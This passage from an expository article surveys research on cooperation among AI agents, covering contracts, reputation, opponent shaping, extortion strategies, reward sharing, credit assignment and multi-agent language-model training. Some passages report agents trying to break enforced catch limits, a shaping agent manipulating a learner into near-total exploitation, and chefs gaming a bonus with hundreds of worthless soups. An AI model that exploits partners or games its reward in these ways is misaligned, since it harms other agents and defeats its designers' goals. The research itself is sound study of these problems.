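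The researchers also simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common. Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 7 to 2. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to at least 99. Selection favoured cooperation once the rules made it profitable, but part of the rise came from driving out models that used the rules badly.

### Changing partners

Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed every round, even though agents could see each new partner's record and reputation can, in theory, support the same outcomes as repeated play with the same partner. The agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. Against a partner that had just defected, they defected 80% to 100% of the time. They therefore punished defection but gave partners little reason to build a good record.

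Adding the records of a partner's previous partners made things worse. In theory this information helps, because it lets an agent tell a partner that exploited somebody from one that punished an exploiter. Tewolde suggests the extra information may have been clutter, and notes that the agents had no way to agree on a norm for interpreting it. A version with a simple public rating might do better. *CoopEval* tests particular designs, so it can't show that reputation in general is weaker than contracts.

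The chance of another round also had little effect on cooperation between fixed partners. Language models may be insensitive to this chance, as they were to risk in the collective-risk dilemma, but the evidence here is weaker. The experiment used chances of 70%, 80% and 90% in a prisoner's dilemma where the grim trigger can sustain cooperation at 50%, so a calculating agent could have cooperated in all three cases. A better test would include a chance below 50%, where cooperation should collapse. With changing partners, cooperation tended to be higher when the chance of another round was lower, which the theory doesn't explain.

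### What a contract cannot cover

Contracts did well in games where the enforcer could see every relevant move. Suppose instead that two firms' agents build software together. A contract can require each agent to deliver its part, but nobody can measure how carefully either worked. An agent gives up 3 points to work carefully, and its careful work brings each firm 2 points. If both work carefully, each ends up 1 point better off than if neither does. But each agent gets back only 2 of the 3 points it gives up, so a selfish agent delivers careless work and still fulfils the contract.

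*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) generalises this problem. When the best action differs between situations that a contract can't distinguish, any single rule is wrong in some of them. The paper proves that if, under every available contract, selfish play sometimes has no equilibrium that achieves the best total, then every contract leaves some of the possible gain unrealised.

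The proof is short because the condition already contains most of the conclusion. The condition can fail, for example when the contract can offer unlimited payments for exactly the right outcome. The result is best read as a precise statement of when contracts fall short, and a designer still has to check whether a given deployment meets the condition.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea by adding a hidden choice between high and low effort to the prisoner's dilemma. Software enforced the agents' contracts but could detect only whether they cooperated or defected. When five language models were told to maximise their own payoff, they cooperated 82% of the time but achieved the best total only about 40% of the time. Most of the loss came from low effort. When told to maximise the group's total, the models achieved the best total almost every time, with or without a contract.

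That second result shows only that the models followed their instructions, not that caring about the group can reliably replace rules. Huang and colleagues warn that a single selfish agent can exploit the others. When not told whose payoff to maximise, four of the five models behaved almost entirely selfishly.

Agents can also write bad contracts. In a shared fishery with predictable regrowth, selfish agents lasted 8.3 months on average with enforced contracts and 6.2 without. But the agents with contracts used the fish less efficiently because they set catch limits far too low. They renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which their contract was clearly inefficient. They also tried to exceed the limit in 28% of rounds, and the software stopped them.

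### Gains in realistic stories

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts such games into 1,535 stories about AI risks, including arms races and election manipulation. In one, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and racing a rival. Across 15 models, copies of the same model playing each other reached the highest total payoff in about 61% of cases, and in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas. When the stories were removed and only the payoffs remained, models defected about 91% of the time. Agents may therefore defect less often in realistic settings than in abstract games like those in *CoopEval*.

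*GT-HARMBENCH* then gave six of the models descriptions of five mechanisms. The rate of best outcomes rose from a baseline of 62% by between 3 percentage points (with contracts) and 31 (with a mediator). This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one in *CoopEval*, but the two papers use the same names for different mechanisms. The mediator in *GT-HARMBENCH* only recommends a move to each agent, which the agent is free to ignore.

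In a prisoner's dilemma, such a recommendation doesn't change the payoffs, so a selfish agent still does better by defecting. Models that cooperated after a recommendation were probably following advice. That may be useful in a deployment where everyone's agents are obedient, but it doesn't protect against an agent that pursues its own payoff.

In games of chicken, two players head towards each other, and each does best by going straight while the other swerves. Cobben and colleagues found that mutual crashes in these games rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. Models often went straight after reading that the other player would swerve. A promise to cooperate helps in a stag hunt, where the best reply is to cooperate too, but in chicken the best reply to a promise to swerve is to go straight.

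### Shaping what a partner learns

So far, each agent has taken its partner's strategy as given. If the partner is still learning, an agent can instead act to change what the partner learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

An ordinary learning agent adjusts its own parameters, θ₁, to raise its expected payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if its partner's parameters θ₂ were fixed. When two such agents learn the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they usually end up defecting. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, in which the agent instead tries to raise

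V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change that the partner's next learning step will make. Because Δθ₂ depends on how the agent plays now, the agent has a reason to reward its partner for cooperating. Two LOLA agents could learn tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes three weaknesses of LOLA. The agent must know how its partner learns, it must estimate noisy second derivatives, and it looks only one learning step ahead. Later methods treat the partner's whole course of learning as one long game, and the agent learns by trial and error how to influence that learning.

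Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to language models, using two copies of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The agents played five episodes of 20 rounds. The ordinary learner updated its weights after every episode, while the shaper updated only after all five, to maximise its total payoff across them. The shaper's prompt included a running count of past outcomes, so it could track how its partner was changing.

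Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection, with 1 point each per round. A shaper averaged 3.96, close to the maximum, and left its partner with 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at first, soon cut back to a level that kept its partner cooperating, and later slowly withdrew most of its remaining cooperation. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play didn't produce this effect, so the extra information alone doesn't explain it.

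The partner's 0.10 is below the 1 point it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting, so no equilibrium of the repeated game would give it so little. Shaping can, because it acts on the partner's learning, and a learner that has almost stopped trying defection may never discover that defecting would earn it more points.

The same method can benefit both agents. In a stag hunt, two ordinary learners averaged payoffs of 1.30 each because they usually settled on hunting hares, while a shaper and its partner averaged 3.96 each. In a prisoner's dilemma where only the shaper received a bonus for mutual cooperation, the partner's average payoff rose from 1 to 2.86. But Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered paying the shaper the sum of both agents' payoffs. At the resulting equilibrium, the shaper cooperates and its partner defects, because an agent that counts both payoffs equally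 will still cooperate with a defector.

The experiments used one small model that could answer only with a single-word move. They show that language models can be vulnerable to shaping while they train, but not how easily an agent could exploit a large model whose weights don't change during use.

### From extortion to cooperation

A model with fixed weights can still adapt to what it reads in its context, and work on extortion shows that this in-context learning makes it a possible target. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma which guarantee that the user's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is a chosen multiple of the partner's gain. One of these strategies cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only the partner defected, and 7/26 after only the user defected. It always defects after mutual defection.

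A partner that always cooperates with this strategy averages 1.91 points, while the extorter averages 3.73. The extorter's gain above 1 point is three times the partner's. A partner that always defects ends up with 1 point, so an agent that looks for the best response will cooperate even though the extorter gets more.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) examined how this vulnerability could lead to cooperation. The researchers used small sequence models trained on the game itself, rather than language models. After training against many partners with fixed rules, an agent could work out whom it was facing within a 100-round game and adapt. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When they paired two extorters and let both continue learning, the pressure each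 put on the other moved them towards mutual cooperation.

Agents learned to cooperate without these separate stages when they played half their training games against other learners and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. When they trained only against each other, or received information identifying their partner, they ended up defecting against each other. Weis and colleagues conclude that having to infer a partner's strategy makes an agent adaptable, and therefore open to influence.

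Varied partners helped cooperation here but were associated with less of it in *CoopEval*. The difference is that Weis and colleagues varied partners only between training games. Each agent kept the same partner for all 100 rounds of a game, so it had time to respond and face the consequences. The fixed length is a weakness because a more capable agent might learn to defect near round 100, although the researchers argue that their small networks play as if the game had no end.

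### Whose future is it?

All these arguments assume that the agent that acts now is the one that gains or loses later. For a software agent, whether this is true depends on how the developer builds and runs it.

An agent with no memory can't punish a partner for defecting, so its partner has little reason to cooperate. A written record can replace memory. In *CoopEval*, the prompt listed only the last three rounds, but in principle that was enough to deter defection. An agent that defected on a cooperator gained 1 point and stood to lose 1 point in each of the next three rounds, a total loss of 1.95 points after discounting at 0.8 per round.

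Replacing an agent shortens its future. Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.9, its owner replaces it with 50% probability after each round, and it places no value on what its successor earns. It should act as if its discount factor were 0.45, which is too low for the grim trigger to sustain cooperation but above the 0.4 required under a fatal rule. Resetting an agent's identity does more harm. If a defector can return under a new name and strangers receive cooperation, it can earn 5 in every round. Its partners can protect themselves by distrusting all newcomers, but this also hurts honest ones.

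If an operator runs a thousand copies under one name, one copy's defection can damage the reputation of all of them. That risk deters the copy only if it treats the others' payoffs as its own, and separate tests are needed to show whether any model does. The operator has a clearer stake because it loses business whatever its agents value. A marketplace may therefore do better to attach records and penalties to operators than to individual agents.

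Copies may have a reason to cooperate even when they will never meet again. If two agents are certain to make the same choice, they each get 3 by cooperating or 1 by defecting. If they match with probability p, an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its partner's expects 3p from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from defecting. It should therefore cooperate when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. An agent that considers only what its choice causes would still defect, because its choice doesn't change its partner's.

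Tewolde reports that language models generally cooperate more when told that their partner is similar to them. But a random similarity score had about as much effect as one based on a meaningful comparison, and the models tended to overestimate how similar they were to others. An agent that makes this mistake will cooperate with partners that are likely to defect.

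## How much reward must learning agents share, and who gets the credit?

Repeated play and contracts leave agents selfish and change the situation they face. A designer who trains the agents can instead change the reward, so that training strengthens whatever helps the group. The simplest method is the mixture of own and group payoffs described earlier, written here with a weight w on the group's average:

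new reward = (1 − w) × own reward + w × group average.

Two agents play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each agent's reward gives weight w to their average payoff and 1 − w to its own. Against a cooperator, an agent gets 3 by cooperating. If it defects, its own payoff is 5 and the average is 2.5, so its reward is 5 − 2.5w. The two rewards are equal at w = 0.8. Against a defector, cooperating yields 2.5w and defecting yields 1, so the rewards are equal at w = 0.4. Cooperating is therefore better against any partner only when w is above 0.8.

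When w is between 0.4 and 0.8, the game becomes a game of chicken, in which each agent's best reply is to do the opposite of its partner. At w = 0.6, for example, an agent whose partner cooperates gets 3.5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, while an agent whose partner defects gets 1 by defecting and 1.5 by cooperating. A designer who shares too little reward may therefore train one agent to exploit the other.

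### Team spirit

OpenAI used this formula to train OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. Each of its five agents controlled one hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the weight w "team spirit".

The weight w affects when a hero should die for its teammates. A hero lost 1 point when it died, although it could return to the game later. Suppose a hero can save two teammates by dying, and the enemy's gains are ignored. At w = 0, the hero loses 1 point by dying and gains nothing by saving the others. At w = 1, every hero loses 0.2 points for each death, so the sacrifice loses the hero 0.2 points but prevents a loss of 0.4. Overall, the sacrifice increases the hero's reward when w is above 5/6, or about 0.83.

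OpenAI ultimately wanted a team spirit of 1, because only the team's success mattered, but lower values worked better early in training. While a hero is still learning to fight, a reward that also reflects four teammates at the same stage makes it harder to tell whether the hero's own attack worked.

### The smallest transfer that works

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) examines how much of its own reward an agent can keep while cooperation remains its best choice whatever the others do. In the example above, w = 0.8 means each agent keeps 60% of its own payoff and receives 40% of the other's.

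The answer depends on the size of the group. Suppose an agent earns 1 point by defecting, or gives the others 3 points in total by cooperating. Each of n agents keeps a fraction s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. By cooperating, an agent gives up s, the part of the 1 point that it would have kept, and gets back 3(1 − s)/(n − 1) from those it helped. It does at least as well by cooperating when

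s ≤ 3/(3 + n − 1).

For ten agents this is 25%, and for a hundred it is about 3%, so large groups must share almost everything.

Sharing reward with only selected agents can avoid this. If the agents form a ring in which each can help only the next one, an agent needs to share reward only with the neighbour that helps it. The table shows the largest fraction of its own reward that each agent in the ring can keep.

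| Number of agents | Everyone shares everything | Equal payments to all | Payments only to the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 33% | 60% | 75% |
| 10 | 10% | 25% | 75% |
| 100 | 1% | 3% | 75% |

If each agent's help reaches everyone equally, targeting brings no such benefit. The designer therefore has to know who affects whom before choosing a scheme.

The method also assumes that a point is worth the same to every agent, and the smallest transfer may not be fair. In one of the paper's examples, mutual cooperation gives one player 9 points and the other 3. The scheme makes the first player give away half its reward to remove its temptation to defect, and both end up with 6. Independent agents might refuse such an agreement, but a developer that trains all the agents can impose it.

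### Sharing among learning agents

In games with thousands of moves, nobody can work out the required share by hand. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated it by training agents to be selfish and then gradually making them share more of their reward. This is a hard test because the agents have to unlearn selfish habits.

In Commons Harvest, seven agents eat apples that grow back faster when more remain nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Groups trained without sharing stripped the patches. The total harvest averaged 295 apples when agents kept 33% of their own reward and 540 when they kept 29%. Sharing more didn't increase the harvest. In Clean Up, where seven agents must clean a river for apples to grow, they did best when they kept 25%. In the mixing formula, keeping 29% and 25% corresponds to w of about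 0.82 and 0.88.

In a recorded run of Clean Up, one agent trained with shared rewards had become a full-time cleaner. It harvested no apples and received only its share of the others' rewards. A selfish learner would have had little reason to take this role.

Willis and colleagues also trained new groups from agents that had previously played alone. Groups that shared rewards at the estimated levels did better than groups that shared everything. The researchers suggest that an agent learns more easily from its own actions when it keeps more of its own reward. This is plausible, but they did only five training runs per setting, and the estimates are approximate. Sharing also left other problems unsolved in Commons Harvest, where even the fully sharing group harvested less than one trained agent would have gathered alone while the other six stood in a corner.

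Partial sharing can produce partial cooperation. Suppose five players each have a dollar to contribute to a fund that they split equally. The fund triples the first 50 cents of each contribution but multiplies the rest by only 1.5. Players contribute the first 50 cents if they keep less than 60% of their own reward, but contribute the second 50 cents only if they keep less than 30%. If everyone keeps 45%, each player therefore contributes only 50 cents.

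A third environment contained mushrooms that rewarded either the agent that ate them or the whole group. Sharing rewards slightly reduced the total reward. Tests showed that the game was not a social dilemma, because eating the group's mushrooms made more of them grow, which eventually benefited the eater too. Agents trained in the usual way failed to discover this because the benefit came much later. An agent that appears selfish may therefore just have failed to learn what is good for it, and changing its incentives may not fix that.

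Mixing rewards also requires knowing what every agent receives. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) tests an alternative in which each agent estimates how much it would value being in another agent's situation. In one experiment, two of five agents valued apples more than the others did, so these estimates were wrong. The poorest agent still ended up with more than it did under a version that used the true rewards. Agents may therefore be able to learn some concern for others without access to others' private payoffs.

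### Private effort and lazy agents

Full sharing can also weaken the incentive to work, as in the fishing crew that splits its catch. If an agent works, the group gains a benefit b, which n agents split equally, but the agent alone loses c. A selfish agent therefore works only if b/n is greater than c.

A designer can remove this problem by including the cost in the shared reward. Each agent then bears c/n and receives b/n, so an agent will work whenever b is greater than c. But a training reward can share only the costs the designer measures, such as computing time.

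Even when agents lose nothing by making an effort, they may learn very little from a shared reward. Suppose ten agents each toss a coin in every episode to decide whether to add 1 point to the group's total. One agent's choice changes the total by 1, while the choices of the other nine typically move it up or down by about 1.5. A learner that sees only the total needs about 36 episodes to estimate one agent's effect with a typical error of half a point. With a hundred agents, it needs about 400.

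Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each agent's action contributed to the group's result. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) explains that when one agent does something useful while another does something unhelpful, a single team reward makes both actions more likely because it doesn't distinguish between their contributions.

The problem can produce "lazy agents", which contribute little because they never learned to do more. In 2018, Peter Sunehag and colleagues described one way this happens. One agent learns a useful behaviour first, and the other's early attempts interfere with it and lower the team's reward, so training teaches the second agent to stay out of the way. Unlike a free rider, which gains something by not working, a lazy agent may gain nothing and would earn more if it learned to help. It therefore needs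 a clearer learning signal, while free riding calls for a better incentive.

### Measuring one agent's contribution

A difference reward compares the group's result with what it would have been without the agent:

Dᵢ = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i),

where G is the group's reward. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed this approach around 2002.

Suppose three robots search rooms that contain items worth 10, 6 and 4 points. Robots A and B both search the first room and C searches the second, so the group earns 16. If A moves to the third room, the group earns 20.

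| Robot | Shared reward | Difference reward | Shared reward after A moves | Difference reward after A moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| B | 16 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 16 | 6 | 20 | 6 |

A's wasted effort is visible in the difference reward but not in the shared reward. When A moves, its difference reward and the group's reward both rise by 4. The two always change by the same amount when only one agent changes its action, because what the group would earn without that agent doesn't depend on what the agent does. An agent that raises its difference reward therefore also raises the group's reward.

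Difference rewards work poorly when agents duplicate each other's work. A and B each receive 0 for searching the most valuable room, although the group would lose 10 points if both left. If both move to the third room at once, the group's total falls to 10. The Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined, would give A and B 5 points each. But the number of possible groups doubles with each added agent, reaching 1,024 with ten agents. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trains language models with credit calculated by removing one agent at a time, which takes less computation.

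Rerunning the task without each agent in turn can also take a lot of computation. Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients, or COMA, instead trains a network called a critic to predict the group's future reward from what all the agents see and do. It then compares the prediction for the action an agent took with the average prediction for the actions it might have taken. If the critic predicts 20 when A searches the third room and 16 when it searches the first, and A chooses each half the time, the average is 18. Training then treats searching the third room as 2 points better than average and searching the first as 2 points worse. The agents need the critic only during training, and afterwards each acts on what it can see.

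Another approach, value decomposition, learns a separate value for each agent's action and adds these values to predict the team's result. A sum can't represent every task. If two agents earn 10 points only when they lift a box together, no pair of separate values gives the right total for all four combinations of lifting and not lifting. Later methods combine the values more flexibly. *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that learns each agent's credit by comparing complete episodes, using only their final outcomes. It had the highest average score of the methods tested on 15 of 16 tasks, which included simulated battles and robots.

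Some contributions remain hard to learn because the agent never sees their effects. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025), agents share one key, and each needs it to open its own door. All of them earn a larger reward if every door opens, so an agent that has used the key must drop it for the next one. At first, the agents failed to learn this. Telling each agent what it had just done helped those trained with a basic learning method, because they could then connect dropping the key with the later reward. It didn't help those trained with more elaborate multi-agent methods, so a more sophisticated way of assigning credit isn't always better.

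### When an agent dies before the reward arrives

When an agent dies to help its group, the group may earn the reward only after the agent's death. Ordinary learning methods stop counting an agent's reward when its episode ends, so they treat a useful sacrifice as worthless. Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021) named this the posthumous credit assignment problem in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*.

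One of their test games, Dungeon Escape, requires a sacrifice. Five agents must get a key from a dragon and use it to open a door. An agent that runs into the dragon kills it and makes it drop the key, but the agent disappears too. If any survivor then carries the key through the door, the group earns 1 point.

Agents trained with PPO, a standard method for single agents, learned to use the key when they saw it. They didn't learn to attack the dragon, because the attacker never received the point. They succeeded about half the time, when an agent hit the dragon by accident, and did worse as they learned to avoid it.

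The usual solution is an absorbing state. When an agent dies, the program keeps it in a dummy state where its actions do nothing, and continues to give it the group's reward until the episode ends. If the others open the door 50 steps after the sacrifice and the discount factor is 0.99, the sacrifice is worth about 0.6 points to the dead agent, so training can now make the sacrifice more likely.

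Absorbing states have several drawbacks. The critic must have room for the largest possible number of agents, even if most are dead, and the computer must store and process data about agents that no longer act. The absorbing state must also look different from anything a living agent could observe. Its value is hard to predict because the same state can precede success or failure.

Cohen and colleagues illustrated the problem with an arithmetic task. A neural network had to average up to ten numbers between 0.25 and 0.75, with zeros in place of any missing numbers. It learned more slowly when more numbers could be missing. With 0.4 as the placeholder instead of zero, the network could not learn the task properly, because 0.4 might also be one of the numbers to average. An attention-based network, which can process lists of different lengths, learned faster without placeholders.

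Their alternative, MA-POCA, uses attention in the same way. Its critic takes only the living agents as input and predicts the reward that the whole group will earn from then on. Suppose an agent attacks the dragon and dies. At the next step, the critic's input includes four living agents and a key, so it predicts that the group will probably succeed. Training uses this higher prediction to judge the dead agent's last action, so the agent can get credit after leaving the game. MA-POCA also compares the action with others the agent could have taken, as COMA does.

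The researchers compared MA-POCA, COMA with absorbing states, and PPO in four games, with ten training runs for each method. In the two games where agents died or new ones appeared, MA-POCA learned much faster than COMA and its results varied less between runs. COMA eventually learned the best behaviour too, so absorbing states slowed learning without preventing it. PPO converged on worse behaviour in all four games.

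MA-POCA also learned slightly faster than COMA in the two games where no agents died, so some of its advantage may come from its network design rather than its treatment of death. The much larger gap in the other games suggests that absorbing states also slowed COMA's learning. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same attention network and change only whether dead agents stay in the data.

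Like other incentives that act through training, this one can produce an agent that dies for its group without caring about the group. Designers have to pass the later reward back to agents if they want the agents to sacrifice themselves, but can leave it out if they want the agents to protect themselves.

### A planner that pays for cooperation

A designer can also add new rewards instead of sharing the agents' existing ones. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) trained a separate planner to do this. The planner observes two learning agents play, then gives each a bonus or a penalty to maximise the sum of their original payoffs.

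The planner's payments don't count towards the sum of both agents' original payoffs, so it can change that sum only by influencing what the agents learn. Like an agent trained with LOLA, it predicts how its choices will affect the next learning step. It then chooses payments that should raise the sum after that step, whereas a LOLA agent shapes its partner's learning for its own benefit.

The agents began with a 25% chance of cooperating and played 4,000 episodes. The researchers then switched the planner off and let the agents learn for another 4,000. The table shows how likely both agents were to cooperate, averaged over ten runs.

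| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After switching the planner off | 0.5% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

In the stag hunt, neither agent gains by leaving mutual cooperation, so a temporary extra reward is enough to establish it. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation collapses when the extra reward ends, because defection is again more rewarding. In chicken, results differ greatly between runs, which the average does not show. These results apply to agents that keep learning. If a developer stopped training before removing the planner, the agents would keep cooperating because their behaviour could no longer change.

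The planner also had to intervene less over time. At first it rewarded the agents for cooperating. Once they usually did, it switched to penalizing defection, which was by then rare.

The planner did worse under more realistic conditions. When it could only move rewards from one agent to the other, mutual cooperation fell to 91% in the prisoner's dilemma and 69% in the stag hunt. Such transfers can't make mutual defection less attractive to both agents. When the planner had to estimate the effects of its rewards from play, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 61%, and the average additional reward per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31. These agents learned only their probability of cooperating. Predicting how a more complex agent will learn would be much harder.

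### Rewards for progress

Designers often add smaller rewards for progress towards a distant goal, a practice called reward shaping. Agents may learn to collect these rewards and ignore the goal. If an agent earns a point for every step towards a door and loses nothing for stepping back, it can earn points indefinitely by walking back and forth.

Potential-based shaping prevents this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

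γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. If the potential is minus the distance to the door and γ is 1, a step forward earns 1 point and a step back costs 1, so walking back and forth earns nothing. Over a whole episode, the terms cancel except for those of the first and last states. If every episode ends at a potential of zero, all routes from the same starting point receive the same total adjustment.

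Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping leaves a single agent's best behaviour unchanged. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the guarantee to several agents in 2011, showing that shaping preserves the game's Nash equilibria. Because it preserves these equilibria, shaping can't remove the reason to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, though it can help agents learn faster and may influence which equilibrium they find in a stag hunt.

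Most reward shaping used in practice has no such guarantee. OpenAI Five received rewards for gold, health and destroyed towers that only loosely followed the potential-based form. In a smaller test without these rewards, the agents still learned to beat a scripted opponent, but they needed far more experience.

### Letting a language model repair the reward

*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) studies how such bonuses fail in the cooking game Overcooked. In one kitchen, a counter separates two chefs, so one must pass ingredients to the other. A soup made from three onions earns 20 points, which the chefs split. The game also gives a chef 3 points for putting an ingredient in the pot and 5 for picking up a cooked soup, even if no customer wants it.

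Chefs trained on these rewards exploited the last bonus. They delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes. All were worthless, and 386 contained only one onion.

The researchers had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, rewrite the reward as code. Before each revision, a diagnostic program checked whether the current reward favoured useless actions and how it divided credit between the agents. The model used these results to change the code, tested each version in short training runs, and kept the one that earned the most points in the actual task.

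Its first fix penalised worthless soups, and the chefs then delivered nothing. Its next version also gave the supplier part of the credit when the cook used an ingredient, and the score in a development run rose to 111. The selected version, which also rewarded the supplier when the cook collected a good soup, scored 129.

Urgun and Gungor then trained new agents on the final rewards. Each score below averages five training runs. In the foraging task, two agents must collect food together, and 1 is a perfect score.

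| Reward used in training | Divided kitchen | Two separate kitchens | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Hand-written bonuses | 66 | 195 | 0.66 |
| Written by the model from training results | 65 | 345 | 0.74 |
| Written by the model with research tools | 37 | 372 | 0.75 |
| The same, with incentive measurements | 87 | 380 | 0.88 |

The measurements helped most where credit was hardest to divide. But the model searched for a reward only once per method and task, and the results varied widely. In the divided kitchen, the advantage over hand-written bonuses could be due to chance. After twice as much training in that kitchen, the repaired reward scored 168 and the reward written from training results scored 163, so the repaired reward's main benefit may be faster learning. The researchers also had to design the measurements separately for each task.

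A further test gives stronger evidence that the supplier should share the credit. Under the repaired reward, using an ingredient earned the cook 4.5 points and the supplier 1.5. When the researchers gave all 6 points to the cook, keeping the team's total the same, the supplier almost stopped supplying usable ingredients, and the average score fell from about 68 to 0.4. The hand-written bonuses failed in the same way when only the chef who acted received them.

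The supplier would still receive 10 points for every good soup, so it had a selfish reason to help. But chefs trained on the task reward alone never learned to deliver one, and an agent can't learn from a reward it almost never receives. The supplier learned from the smaller, earlier reward that passing ingredients was useful. This works only if the training method keeps the agents' rewards separate. If it adds them into one team reward, both ways of dividing the 6 points become identical.

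## What does training language models on a shared reward teach them?

Dividing credit is harder when the agents are language models, because a team may generate millions of tokens before it learns how well it did. The simplest solution is to give every agent the same credit. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) at the company General Reasoning trained a model this way, then tested how it behaved in social dilemmas and when it could report wrongdoing to people.

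### One result for the whole organisation

Each task goes first to a chief, which plans the work, hires up to eight specialists, such as a data engineer or a quantitative analyst, and writes each a description of its role. All the agents are the same model, Avalon-M1-Mini, with identical weights, so they differ only in what they have read and written so far. They work in parallel, share files and post to channels on a message board. Any of them can also read everything a teammate has seen or written, including its reasoning.

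To train the model, the researchers run 16 organisations on the same task and add up each one's reward, without estimating which agent was responsible for it. Suppose the task is to write a program, and the organisations pass 60 tests on average. If one passes 75, training makes everything its agents wrote more likely, from the chief's plan to the specialists' messages and private reasoning. It makes all of this less likely for an organisation that passes 45.

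A specialist that wasted an hour in the winning organisation therefore gets as much credit as the one that found the crucial bug. Training can still work, because useful habits turn up more often in good teams than in bad ones and so get more credit than blame. Useless habits turn up about as often in both, so their credit and blame roughly cancel out, but only with a lot of data. Late in training, a single step used up to 900 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or 14,400 in total.

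A shared reward gives agents no reason to hurry. If one agent could earn as much by doing the task alone, hiring others would bring no benefit. The researchers therefore stopped each organisation at a deadline and counted only what it had earned by then, which made parallel work worthwhile. The deadline rose from two hours to just over five during training. They also penalised organisations that hired fewer specialists than allowed, so the amount of hiring is weak evidence that the model had learned that hiring was useful.

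### Training only the coordinator

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. To teach it teamwork, the company trained only the orchestrator, the agent that divides up the task. The subagents ran on frozen earlier versions of the model.

Moonshot chose this design because of the credit problem. If the subagents are frozen, training only has to assign credit to the orchestrator's decisions. The drawback is that the subagents learn nothing about working together.

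The orchestrator can also settle into doing everything itself, so Moonshot added a reward for creating subagents. That alone would encourage it to create many subagents with nothing useful to do, so a second reward depends on whether they finish their subtasks. Both rewards shrink to zero during training.

Moonshot also limits the number of steps on the longest path through the work. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents then take 10, 4 and 4 steps in parallel, the longest path is 11 steps. Splitting the same work evenly, with 6 steps each, shortens the path to 7. Adding a fourth subagent with a pointless task doesn't shorten it.

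According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, the orchestrator can direct up to 100 subagents and finish up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls Kimi K2.5 the best-documented industrial example it found, but notes that others can't reproduce the training from what Moonshot has published.

### When equal credit is enough

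Avalon-M1 shows that freezing the other agents isn't necessary. *s³* (2026) describes a similar recipe, in which every message and every piece of private reasoning gets the team's credit. It compares each team with other teams that attempted the same problem, because comparing teammates who all have the same reward would teach nothing. It also gives every team equal weight, so talkative teams don't dominate the training.

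The benefit of a finer measure of credit seems to depend on team size. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) found that a less noisy signal for each agent did not improve training in teams of three. In teams of nine, the researchers gave different signals to copies of the same agent, so that the copies had the same teammates and luck. Copies that learned from an estimated difference reward beat those that learned from the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. Avalon's largest organisations also have nine agents, so they might have learned faster with individual credit.

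Avalon's agents also had little reason to free-ride, because they weren't individually penalized for effort. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026), small game-playing agents shared a reward for putting onions in a pot, but each was penalized for its own movements and collisions. In all 30 training runs with a standard method, one agent learned to avoid moving while its partner did the work. The free-riding disappeared when the researchers trained the agents to be wary of relying on their partners.

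*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) trains language models with a penalty of 0.1 points for each query an agent makes, while half of the agent's reward depends on the team's success. A query that helps only the team therefore increases the agent's expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points. A company that charged each agent for its own computing time would likewise discourage agents from doing work that mainly helps the team, and Avalon-M1 provides no evidence of how well its training recipe would work under such charges.

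### Better results, mostly from more computing

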